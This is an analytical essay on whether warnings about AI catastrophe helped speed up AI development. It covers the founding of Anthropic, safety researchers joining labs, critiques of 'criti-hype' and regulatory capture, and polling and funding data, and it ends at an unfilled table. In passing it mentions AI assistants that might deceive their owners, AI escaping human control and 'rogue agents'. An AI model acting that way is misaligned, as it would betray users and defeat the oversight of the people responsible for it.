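Safety-minded staff at OpenAI then founded a rival to it, Anthropic, much as OpenAI's founders had set up a rival to Google. One of them, Dario Amodei, had worked on safety at OpenAI and co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and three other future founders of Anthropic also co-wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (January 2020), which showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. Any competitor could conclude from this that spending more money would produce a better model.

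Members of this group had several safety reasons for scaling models up. They thought someone else would soon build larger models anyway, and that being ahead would give them time to make the models safe before release. Some also argued that holding back would let unused computing power pile up, and AI would later advance in one dangerous jump. These arguments depend on the leading developers being able to decide when to release a model, but Amodei's group did not control OpenAI. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020, and according to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei felt Altman had misled him.

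In 2021 Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they presented as a company that would put safety first. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Altman had made much the same argument to Musk in 2015, naming Google as the developer to worry about.

Anthropic fits the pattern most closely, since people worried about AI founded, funded and joined it. Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million and put in $25 million himself. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, also invested. Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Bankman-Fried was then one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and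 treats AI risk as a priority.

Tallinn defends investing in something he fears by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He also spends the proceeds on AI safety. But he thinks it's plausible that having "aligned" investors helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and he discussed the investment with Soares and Yudkowsky at about the time he made it. He admits that the criticism is fair if his choice is seen as a policy that other people like him will also follow. A whole community's decision to support a company might have much more effect than one investor's money. Wei Dai, a computer engineer in the same community, turned down the chance to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval and partly because owning a stake might bias his judgement.

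The race argument is that each group should make sure the most trustworthy developer is the first to develop powerful AI. Anthropic's founding also shows why this is so hard to achieve. Each group trusts itself most, so the number of competitors grows. People who distrusted Google started OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI started Anthropic. Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later.

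### Where safety researchers go to work

The founders were a small group. Warnings could also help capabilities research in a more ordinary way, if people train in AI safety and then take jobs building AI. The MATS programme pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Its announcement *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 people have taken part and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security.

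An older survey, from 2024, has more detail. It drew responses from 72 alumni of the first four rounds, 46% of those eligible. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of them described their work as alignment or control research, and only three, or 4%, said they were working on AI capabilities. By their own descriptions, one of the three was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, one combined alignment with pretraining there, and one was at a start-up incubator working on "AI safety-boosting startups". Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and it strongly affects how capable the model will be. A quick hand count of 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, produced a similar figure, with about 4.5% of people working at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

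These numbers suggest that safety training does not mainly produce capabilities researchers. They probably slightly understate how many people move into capabilities work, because people who have left the safety field have less reason to answer its surveys. They also include safety jobs at frontier labs as safety work, even if those jobs improve the labs' products. And head counts don't measure each person's influence, so if Amodei had been one of 100 alumni of a safety programme, he would have counted for only 1% of the results.

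Joe Carlsmith has explained why someone worried about AI might join a lab. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks from advanced AI, and left in 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He argues that frontier labs can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as showing the industry how to test models for danger and providing credible evidence of any danger they find. He weighs this against Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, and says he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic.

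Carlsmith thinks a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm, so the question of whether Anthropic does harm doesn't have to settle his choice about working there. This is true of individuals, but it makes the overall effect harder to see. If a hundred people each judge that their own job is useful, none of them has to decide whether the company should exist. Carlsmith also acknowledges that Anthropic may already employ too much of the safety community's talent, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to it. He lists ways that a salary, company shares and like-minded colleagues could distort his views.

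Two Anthropic employees who agreed about the risk of AI made different choices about staying at the company. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with everyone's lives by racing towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, stayed. He responded publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such responses more shocking than the resignation.

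### Two recent departures

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China did. He then started an investment fund of the same name to bet on companies that would gain from rapid progress in AI. By autumn 2025 it was managing more than $1.5 billion.

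Aschenbrenner's career shows that the same forecasts can support a safety job, a call for a national race and an investment strategy. His fund may have had less effect on AI than its size suggests, because it mostly trades shares of listed companies, and buying a share from another investor gives the company no new money. His essay probably mattered more, because it argued for a race on grounds of national security, which people in Washington already cared about.

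In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. Epoch tracks and forecasts AI progress, and much of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise office and programming tasks, and its stated goal is to automate all work. Many people in AI safety were dismayed because they had helped fund and promote the research that made the founders' reputations.

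Barnett and his co-founders brought to Mechanize their expertise in forecasting AI and a belief that it will transform the economy. They did not start the company out of fear. Barnett thinks that the risk of catastrophe is fairly low and that people will die if AI is delayed. The founders have since argued that technology follows a largely fixed course, and that people can choose only whether to hasten full automation or leave others to start it. This is the race argument without the fear, and it suggests that the forecast in a warning about AI can motivate people to build it even when they reject the claim that it is dangerous.

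### AI progress without the warnings

These histories don't show how much more slowly AI would have developed if nobody had warned about it. Most of the technology came from people with aims other than preventing human extinction. Nvidia developed its graphics processors, or GPUs, for video games. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two of them to train AlexNet, an image-recognition system that cut the error rate in a leading contest from about 26% to 15%. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which they had tested mainly on translation.

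Companies were also already competing hard for AI researchers. In an email to Musk in February 2016, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman listed what competitors were paying. Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had informally offered another about $1.25 million. These companies wanted to improve advertising, search and translation, and they would have kept hiring even if OpenAI had never existed.

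Still, there is fairly good evidence that OpenAI brought the present race forward. Google and DeepMind were the two organisations best placed to build large language models, but both hesitated until OpenAI forced them to move. Google had invented the transformer and had its own chatbots by 2021, but did not release them widely. Hao reports that even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, could not persuade executives to invest much more in large language models. The LessWrong *Book review* says that DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Google declared an internal "code red" only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

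Some critics guess that OpenAI and the people who later founded Anthropic sped the industry up by at least a few years. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use allow a rough estimate. If spending on hardware had stayed flat, effective compute would have grown about 4.5-fold a year instead of elevenfold, and five years' progress would have taken about eight years. If spending had grown 1.6-fold a year, the same progress would have taken about six. The delay without these people could have been longer, since a race also attracts people who improve the algorithms, or shorter, since Google and others would have spent more eventually. These figures make a delay of a few years plausible, but not one of several decades.

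A few more years of safety research could matter a good deal. In Bostrom's model, if the research cuts a 50% risk by a tenth of what remains each year, three more years reduce it to about 36%. That assumes the research would have gone just as well without advanced models to study or frontier labs to pay for much of it.

### Torres's charge

Torres goes much further, arguing in the Salon article that no group has done more to accelerate the race to AGI than the people who warn about it, and that there would probably be no race without them. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain. Torres traces the problem to the belief that someone will build AGI anyway and to these people's confidence that they are the best ones to do it.

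Torres is right about the connections, and about how much the race argument explains. The comparison with accelerationists is less convincing. The online movement called "effective accelerationism" began in 2022, after DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) had been founded. If accelerationists include everyone who wanted to profit from better AI, they did far more. By Torres's own figures, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024, and Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic. Early money matters more than its size suggests, because a company that fails in its first year never attracts billions. But the race needed both early funding and commercial investment, and Torres gives commercial investment very little weight.

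Torres also concludes that governments should stop listening to the people who helped start the race. Their record is a good reason to be wary when they propose another company, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A government that ignored everyone who had contributed to AI would have few experts left to consult.

People who defend the warnings say that silence would have been risky too. They argue that if commercial incentives were going to produce AGI eventually, then without Yudkowsky and Bostrom it would have arrived somewhat later, in a world where hardly anyone had thought about the danger. One LessWrong commenter objected that nobody should blame Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima. Others argue that if worried people refuse to work on AI, the labs will fill with people who aren't worried, and that a small delay might not be worth that.

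The argument about silence justifies publishing warnings much better than it justifies building AI, because people could always publish a warning without founding a company or investing in one, as Wei Dai's refusal shows. Torres's strongest examples are therefore Musk and Tallinn, who put money into the race they were warning about. Yudkowsky is a harder case because he has tried for years to talk people out of building AGI, and he contributed to the race through his writing, his conferences and an introduction to Peter Thiel.

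## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve as advertising

Most of the people who founded or funded frontier labs out of fear had read the warnings closely and believed them. Critics of the industry say that the warnings also serve as advertising to customers, shareholders and politicians who have never read Yudkowsky, because a company that calls its product a threat to humanity is telling them that the product is powerful.

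### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 blog post. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes Vinsel's definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." A company exaggerates what its technology can do, and a critic believes the exaggeration and objects to the consequences, which passes the sales pitch on to the critic's readers. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the "mind-control ray" that the writer Cory Doctorow accuses Mark Zuckerberg of selling to investors. A campaigner who warns that Meta's advertisements control people's minds is telling advertisers what Meta would like them to hear.

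Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to AI. The best-known version is in Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025), which opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023 where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their p(doom) and got answers from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such talk "a ruse" that makes AI developers look powerful and distracts everyone else from the harm that automated systems already do. In the KQED interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that "doomers" and "boosters" hold "the same position with just a different twist at the end", because both say that AI is imminent and inevitable. That describes people who accept the race argument, but not Yudkowsky, who thinks governments can and should prevent superintelligence.

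A warning is hype only if it exaggerates. A pharmacist who correctly says that a drug can kill in large doses is not promoting the drug. The charge of criti-hype therefore needs a separate argument that AI is less powerful than the warnings suggest, and Seymour offers one. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, people who fear AI start by using "goal" as shorthand for what a system regularly does, then come to treat the goal as a real cause that can produce new and dangerous goals. But the danger depends on what a system does, whether or not "goal" is the right word for what causes its behavior. A chess program has no inner life either, and it still makes moves that protect its king.

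Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024, at what felt to them like the height of a bubble. AI's results in mathematics and cybersecurity since then have made that view harder to defend. But the critics could concede all this and still be right that warnings sell AI, because an advertisement can be true.

### Three ways a warning could pay

In the marketing version of the argument, warnings make AI seem more powerful and so attract customers and investors. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes this case in a Fortune article, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026): "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and that AI companies need a story big enough to justify such sums.

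Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that executives called for a slowdown in September 2026 just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. *AI and the falling sky*, an academic paper, makes a similar case and adds that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates about the ethics of their own products.

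Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute where Hanna works, and Émile Torres make a more sweeping version of this argument. Their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", a group of overlapping ideologies that runs from transhumanism to longtermism, traces the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that people in the AGI movement use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. The history of these ideas doesn't show that companies use them to evade accountability today, so that claim needs separate evidence. Their remedy is surprisingly close to Aguirre's "Tool AI". They want researchers to give up on an all-knowing machine and build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety.

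The regulatory-capture story is that warnings lead to rules that protect large companies from smaller ones. If AI is too dangerous for most people to build, perhaps governments should trust only a few big, well-connected companies with it. Alexander considers this the most popular of the three stories.

### Sincere people can still advertise

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander calls all three "clearly false", for three reasons.

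One of his arguments is that experts with nothing to sell are worried too. Besides the 2024 survey of AI researchers, he cites Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and now campaigns about the risks. He also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. (Hanna told KQED that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, works at OpenAI. That author is Kokotajlo, who had left the year before it came out.) Meanwhile, Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

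Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner, is a less clear-cut example than Alexander suggests. Bender and Hanna recount that Google bought his company for $44 million and employed him for over a decade. But he quit in 2023 to speak freely, which suggests that his warnings were not meant to promote Google.

Alexander's next reason is that the leaders of AI companies were giving these warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in technology.

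These two points are good evidence that people who warn about AI mean what they say. They count against any claim that executives invented the danger, whether to sell products, change the subject or shape the law, but the better critics don't claim this. Seymour has no doubt that the Anthropic employees who spoke out in September believed what they said. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Lennard thinks they are convenient whatever the executives believe.

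Warnings can serve as advertising even when the people giving them don't intend it. Boston's censors in the 1920s wanted to stop people reading certain novels, but publishers found that a ban in Boston helped sell them elsewhere. Alexander's independent experts may even be the most effective advertisers AI has, because people tend to trust a reviewer more than a manufacturer. His point about early beliefs explains why Amodei holds his views, but a company still decides which of its leader's sincere views to present to the press, and when.

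Alexander's remaining reason is that such schemes would be "incredibly dumb" as business. This applies to all three versions as deliberate plans, and it has some support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) observes that executives in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks. It also cites a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to the dangers of its technology. A company that regarded alarm as free publicity would have little reason to do that, although it might still want to control which warnings became public.

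Alexander quotes a New Yorker story suggesting that at least one executive did not see caution as a way to make money. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

### Customers and investors

The inference in Serazio's joke about work emails has some basis, because people fear superintelligence for being good at planning, persuasion and programming, all of which employers pay for. The danger of a nuclear reactor, by contrast, doesn't suggest it would be good at office work. A customer who believes the warning has some reason to expect a capable assistant, but has also heard that the assistant might deceive its owner, which is a reason not to buy it.

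Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If the companies thought fear sold subscriptions, one would expect to find it in their paid advertisements.

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 is a better example for the marketing version. The company presented the model as exceptionally powerful and dangerous. In *Capitalist Unrealism*, Katch quotes the journalist Brian Merchant on the press coverage that followed, and calls it a success for "doom marketing". The warning and the product launch were the same event, so the warning almost certainly publicised the product. It is much harder to say how many customers the danger attracted, because a model able to do serious damage would have interested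 buyers for its abilities, and Anthropic would have had to mention those in any honest launch.

Investors may respond differently from customers because they care about how large the market could become. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that warnings increase investment in AI and found none, but this is weak evidence that they don't, because nobody appears to have tested it directly. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, while warnings became much more common. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both by exciting investors and frightening other people. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence and has an interest in this conclusion, but the explanation is still plausible.

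Share prices are weak evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe serve as advertising. Lennard, who finds the warnings suspiciously convenient, acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. If fear made investors keener, one might have expected those stocks to rise. But this was one episode lasting a few days, shares fall for many reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time. LeCun's company also suggests that investors will put billions into AI without warnings of catastrophe.

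Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy are still the clearest cases of warnings attracting money. But they were trying to make a dangerous technology safer, so their funding is weak evidence that ordinary investors find the prospect of extinction attractive.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether warnings of catastrophe work as advertising. They could show professional investors the same business plan with and without a warning from the founder, and ask how much they would invest. They could run a similar test with managers choosing software.

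The belief that AI is very powerful can do harm even if it attracts no investors. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) blames overstated claims about AI for the technology's use in war and health care, where people who don't understand it may accept its mistakes. Optimistic claims could cause this as easily as warnings, and perhaps more easily, because a hospital manager who has heard that AI might escape human control has a reason to monitor it.

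### What people think after reading a warning

The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from immediate harms has been properly tested, at least on members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias, another read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated various harms.

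The table shows how ratings differed between people who read about existential threats and people who read nothing. Dashes mark questions that the experiment did not include in that form.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
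| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, even after a correction for the study's large number of hypotheses. If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the lower three rows would show minus signs, but they contain only one. In May, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction. This result did not recur in the larger June experiment. In February, the warnings made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. In June, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

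Hoes seems unlikely to have wanted to help the safety camp. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reproduces her announcement of the results, in which she called the existential threats "sci-fi doom".

The experiments also provide less direct evidence about the marketing version. Reading the warnings raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In June, on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 and could have been chance. This weakly supports the first step in Serazio's argument, that warnings make AI seem more powerful, in the sense of more dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask whether AI also seemed more useful, or whether people wanted to buy it or invest in it. In May they asked a closer question, how powerful people thought AI was, but their article doesn't report the answers. The control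 group read nothing, so part of the difference could come from reading any news about AI.

Five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of coverage. More importantly, a reader can worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can lead with two stories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments count against the simple claim that warnings distract individuals, but leave open how warnings affect research funding, regulation and the public agenda.

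Many critics' real concern is that agenda. Bender and Hanna contrast the Senate's discussion of p(doom) with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because facial recognition software had matched him to someone else's theft. Senators who spend an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on Williams's case, however much their voters care about both. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball adds that journalists covering the September warnings seldom asked whether people who build AI are the right people to predict its effect on civilisation. He blames the industry for setting the terms of the debate.

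There is some evidence on this, but nothing as strong as an experiment. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines for the claim that alarmist coverage of AI often fits the theme of existential risk. The study describes what newspapers print but doesn't show what they would have printed otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on it were still receiving money. They add that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes. Present harms therefore remained a political issue when warnings of extinction became common, though they might have received more attention without those warnings.

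Attention to one danger can also help efforts to address another. A week before Seymour's essay, Jacobin ran Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which cites both security dangers and mass job losses as reasons to challenge the AI industry's power. A company that hoped warnings would quiet its critics would be taking a considerable risk, because frightened voters may want more regulation of everything it does.

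### Rules that favour large companies

Regulation can protect large companies from competition even when it raises their costs. Suppose a licence to train large models costs $20 million a year in audits and paperwork. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might gain more from losing competitors than it spent on the licence.

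This can happen even when most supporters of a rule are sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws increased their own sales. Alexander's independent experts show that AI regulation has many sincere supporters, but this doesn't rule out that others support it because they would profit from it.

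Whether regulation favours large AI companies depends mainly on what the rules require. A licence that every developer must buy would favour them, but a law that covers only the largest models would apply to the companies issuing the warnings and not to start-ups. California's legislature passed a bill of this second kind, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Swoboda and colleagues report that he feared it would burden the state's AI companies, and objected that it overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The veto is some evidence that warnings of catastrophe are not an easy way to capture regulators.

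Critics also disagree about whether the companies want strict rules or weak ones. In September, Amodei proposed government regulation, common safety standards and outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called these measures "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Weak rules would suit a company that wanted to look responsible, but would do little to keep competitors out. A company might want strict rules for newcomers and weak ones for itself, but anyone who suspects this would need to support it with the text of a particular proposal.

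Matthew Petti's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) makes a related argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. It argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. OpenAI's early plan to become less open as AI advanced partly supports the point about transparency, and a company that keeps its methods secret for safety also keeps them from its competitors.

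## How advances in AI spread the warnings, and whether the two feed each other

AI companies' products have helped to spread warnings about AI. In 2023 Jan Kulveit, who was then explaining AI risk to the Czech media, argued that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably done more to spread and normalise fear of an AI catastrophe than all earlier safety outreach combined. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so polls from before and after those dates offer a rough test of his claim.

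### Before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence for Kulveit's claim comes from Britain, where YouGov (2023) has asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose only from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, despite six years of public warnings and OpenAI's release of GPT-3. About 15 months later, after a capable model had become available to anyone with a browser, it was 17%.

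AI was the only cause that more people chose than before, though it remained far behind nuclear war, which 55% chose. The share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten. People seem to have become more worried about AI as a cause of extinction without becoming more worried about extinction overall.

The warnings also became louder that spring. The Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov linked the rise in concern to the headlines, though its poll can't separate the effect of the statement from that of ChatGPT. Newspapers probably gave the statement so much space because their readers had just discovered chatbots. In a piece excerpted by OODA Loop, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven gave his impression that public discussion had gone from funny sea shanties to human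 extinction in six months.

American polls cover a longer period after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race.

| Date | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | – |
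| December 2022 | 38% | – |
| April 2023 | – | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | – |
| November 2023 | – | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | – |
| November–December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| June 2026 | 52% | – |

Pew's figure rose 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's release and has hardly changed since. While AI became much more capable between April 2023 and the end of 2024, fear of extinction fell ten points, and it later rose part of the way back. Better AI therefore doesn't always produce more fear, and people's first encounter with a chatbot seems to have mattered more than later improvements.

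The April 2023 figure may also be unusually high. YouGov asked 20,810 people the question, the last of three in the poll, only days after Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* and the open letter calling for a pause. The word "concerned" is ambiguous too, because someone can find the idea of extinction very concerning and still think it very unlikely.

Advances in AI may still be turning people against it, but worry has recently grown most clearly about jobs. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026), though people who fear for their jobs do not necessarily accept any of Yudkowsky's claims. The share who expect AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and was 46% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Roser (2026) compared five surveys and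 found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in each.

Even people who accept the warning may not act on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues.

AI researchers reacted differently from the public. AI Impacts surveyed them in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in October 2023. In the first survey, their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the second, that date moved up to 2047. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, stayed at 5%. Because of the new models, researchers came to think powerful AI was closer, a premise the two camps share, but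 the typical researcher did not come to think it was more dangerous.

### Papers and money

Safety research grew quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A keyword count on a large preprint server found 351 AI safety papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. AI research in general was also growing, and some of these papers concern methods that companies use in every commercial chatbot. Still, the number of safety papers more than doubled in both 2023 and 2024, after growing by about a fifth in 2022.

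Philanthropic funding followed a different pattern. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety peaked at about $82 million in 2021, before ChatGPT, and came to about $28 million in 2024. Governments reacted sooner, with Britain, Canada and Australia together committing more than $200 million to safety institutes and related research, nearly all of it from 2023 onwards.

Philanthropic funding increased later. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each major funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026, which adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the largest item, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, covers catastrophic risks in general. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.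 The increase is still clearly large, though it may be less than threefold.

Part of this money now comes from AI companies' success. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and many of Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give away much of their wealth. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports an estimate that these sources hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out 10% a year would provide $37 billion annually, though the projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Only a fraction would go to safety. In the base case of the scenario model *AI safety philanthropic capital*, annual safety funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly flat until 2035.

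AI progress can fund safety work without changing public opinion about extinction, because Anthropic's employees have more to donate when investors value the company more highly. Conversely, TNW points out that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for independent scrutiny of AI. Donors who depend on a company's shares might also hesitate to fund campaigns that would reduce the value of those shares.

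Some funders have tried to avoid that conflict. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving donates its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Jaan Tallinn has a financial interest in Anthropic, but his priorities for giving still include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, so profits from Anthropic could help pay for restrictions on the company.

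### Kulveit's two-way account

Kulveit's claim about ChatGPT was half of a larger argument. In one direction, the race to build AGI makes catastrophe easier to imagine. Each new model gives people something specific to worry about and draws more attention and talent to the problem.

The warnings may also advance AI. Kulveit thinks that when a certain type of person hears that AI will become immensely powerful within our lifetimes and that someone is bound to build it, they want to take part, because they would much rather have a careful, pro-human developer in front than a careless one. He argued that Elon Musk's fears, by leading to OpenAI, probably did more to advance AGI than all the enthusiasm of futurists like Ray Kurzweil had done until then. The early histories of the AI companies partly support this, though commercial investment later dwarfed Musk's contribution.

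Kulveit offered this as one perspective among several and called the two memeplexes symbiotic only "to some extent". He also worried that a community organised around a shared fear of AI might reward its members for high estimates of doom and be slow to recognise progress on alignment. In interviews, he preferred to talk about people losing control of the future rather than about everyone's children dying.

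A reader who accepted neither camp's premises was frustrated that publicity for either side spread the belief that godlike AI was coming soon. Another reader doubted that the warnings helped the builders overall. The warnings might lead a few people into capabilities research, this reader argued, but would probably lead many more into safety work or politics, where they could slow the builders down.

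### The toxoplasma comparison

Kulveit's remark about symbiosis prompted a LessWrong post in April 2023, *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* Its title borrows from Scott Alexander's essay *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014). Toxoplasma is a parasite that lives in cats and passes to rats through cat droppings. It makes the rats less wary of cats, so cats eat them and pick up the parasite again.

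Alexander suggested that some ideas also need two hosts. He called jihad and the war on terror "as complementary as caterpillars and butterflies". American bombing in Afghanistan angers young men, some of whom become terrorists, and their attacks make Americans demand more bombing. Each side believes it is fighting the other, but both are making the conflict grow.

Alexander's explanation is that controversy attracts attention. Most people who learn about factory farming dislike it, so a responsible charity that criticizes it gets ignored, while the animal-rights group PETA makes people furious and becomes famous. Alexander saw the same thing on his blog, where posts about charity drew about 2,000 views and his most divisive posts about 16,000.

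This attention can strengthen the other side. After the protests over a police shooting in Ferguson, Missouri, the share of white Americans who were confident that their local police treated races equally rose from 35% to 52%. Alexander thought many were reacting against the protesters, though he allowed that the wording of the question might explain the change, since local police may have looked good compared with Ferguson's.

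The comparison fits AI only partly. Outrage carries Alexander's parasite from one host to the other, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the warnings.

### Seven pieces of evidence

The LessWrong post claims that warnings of doom speed up capabilities research, which in turn spreads the warnings. Its seven pieces of evidence vary a lot in strength.

| Evidence | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
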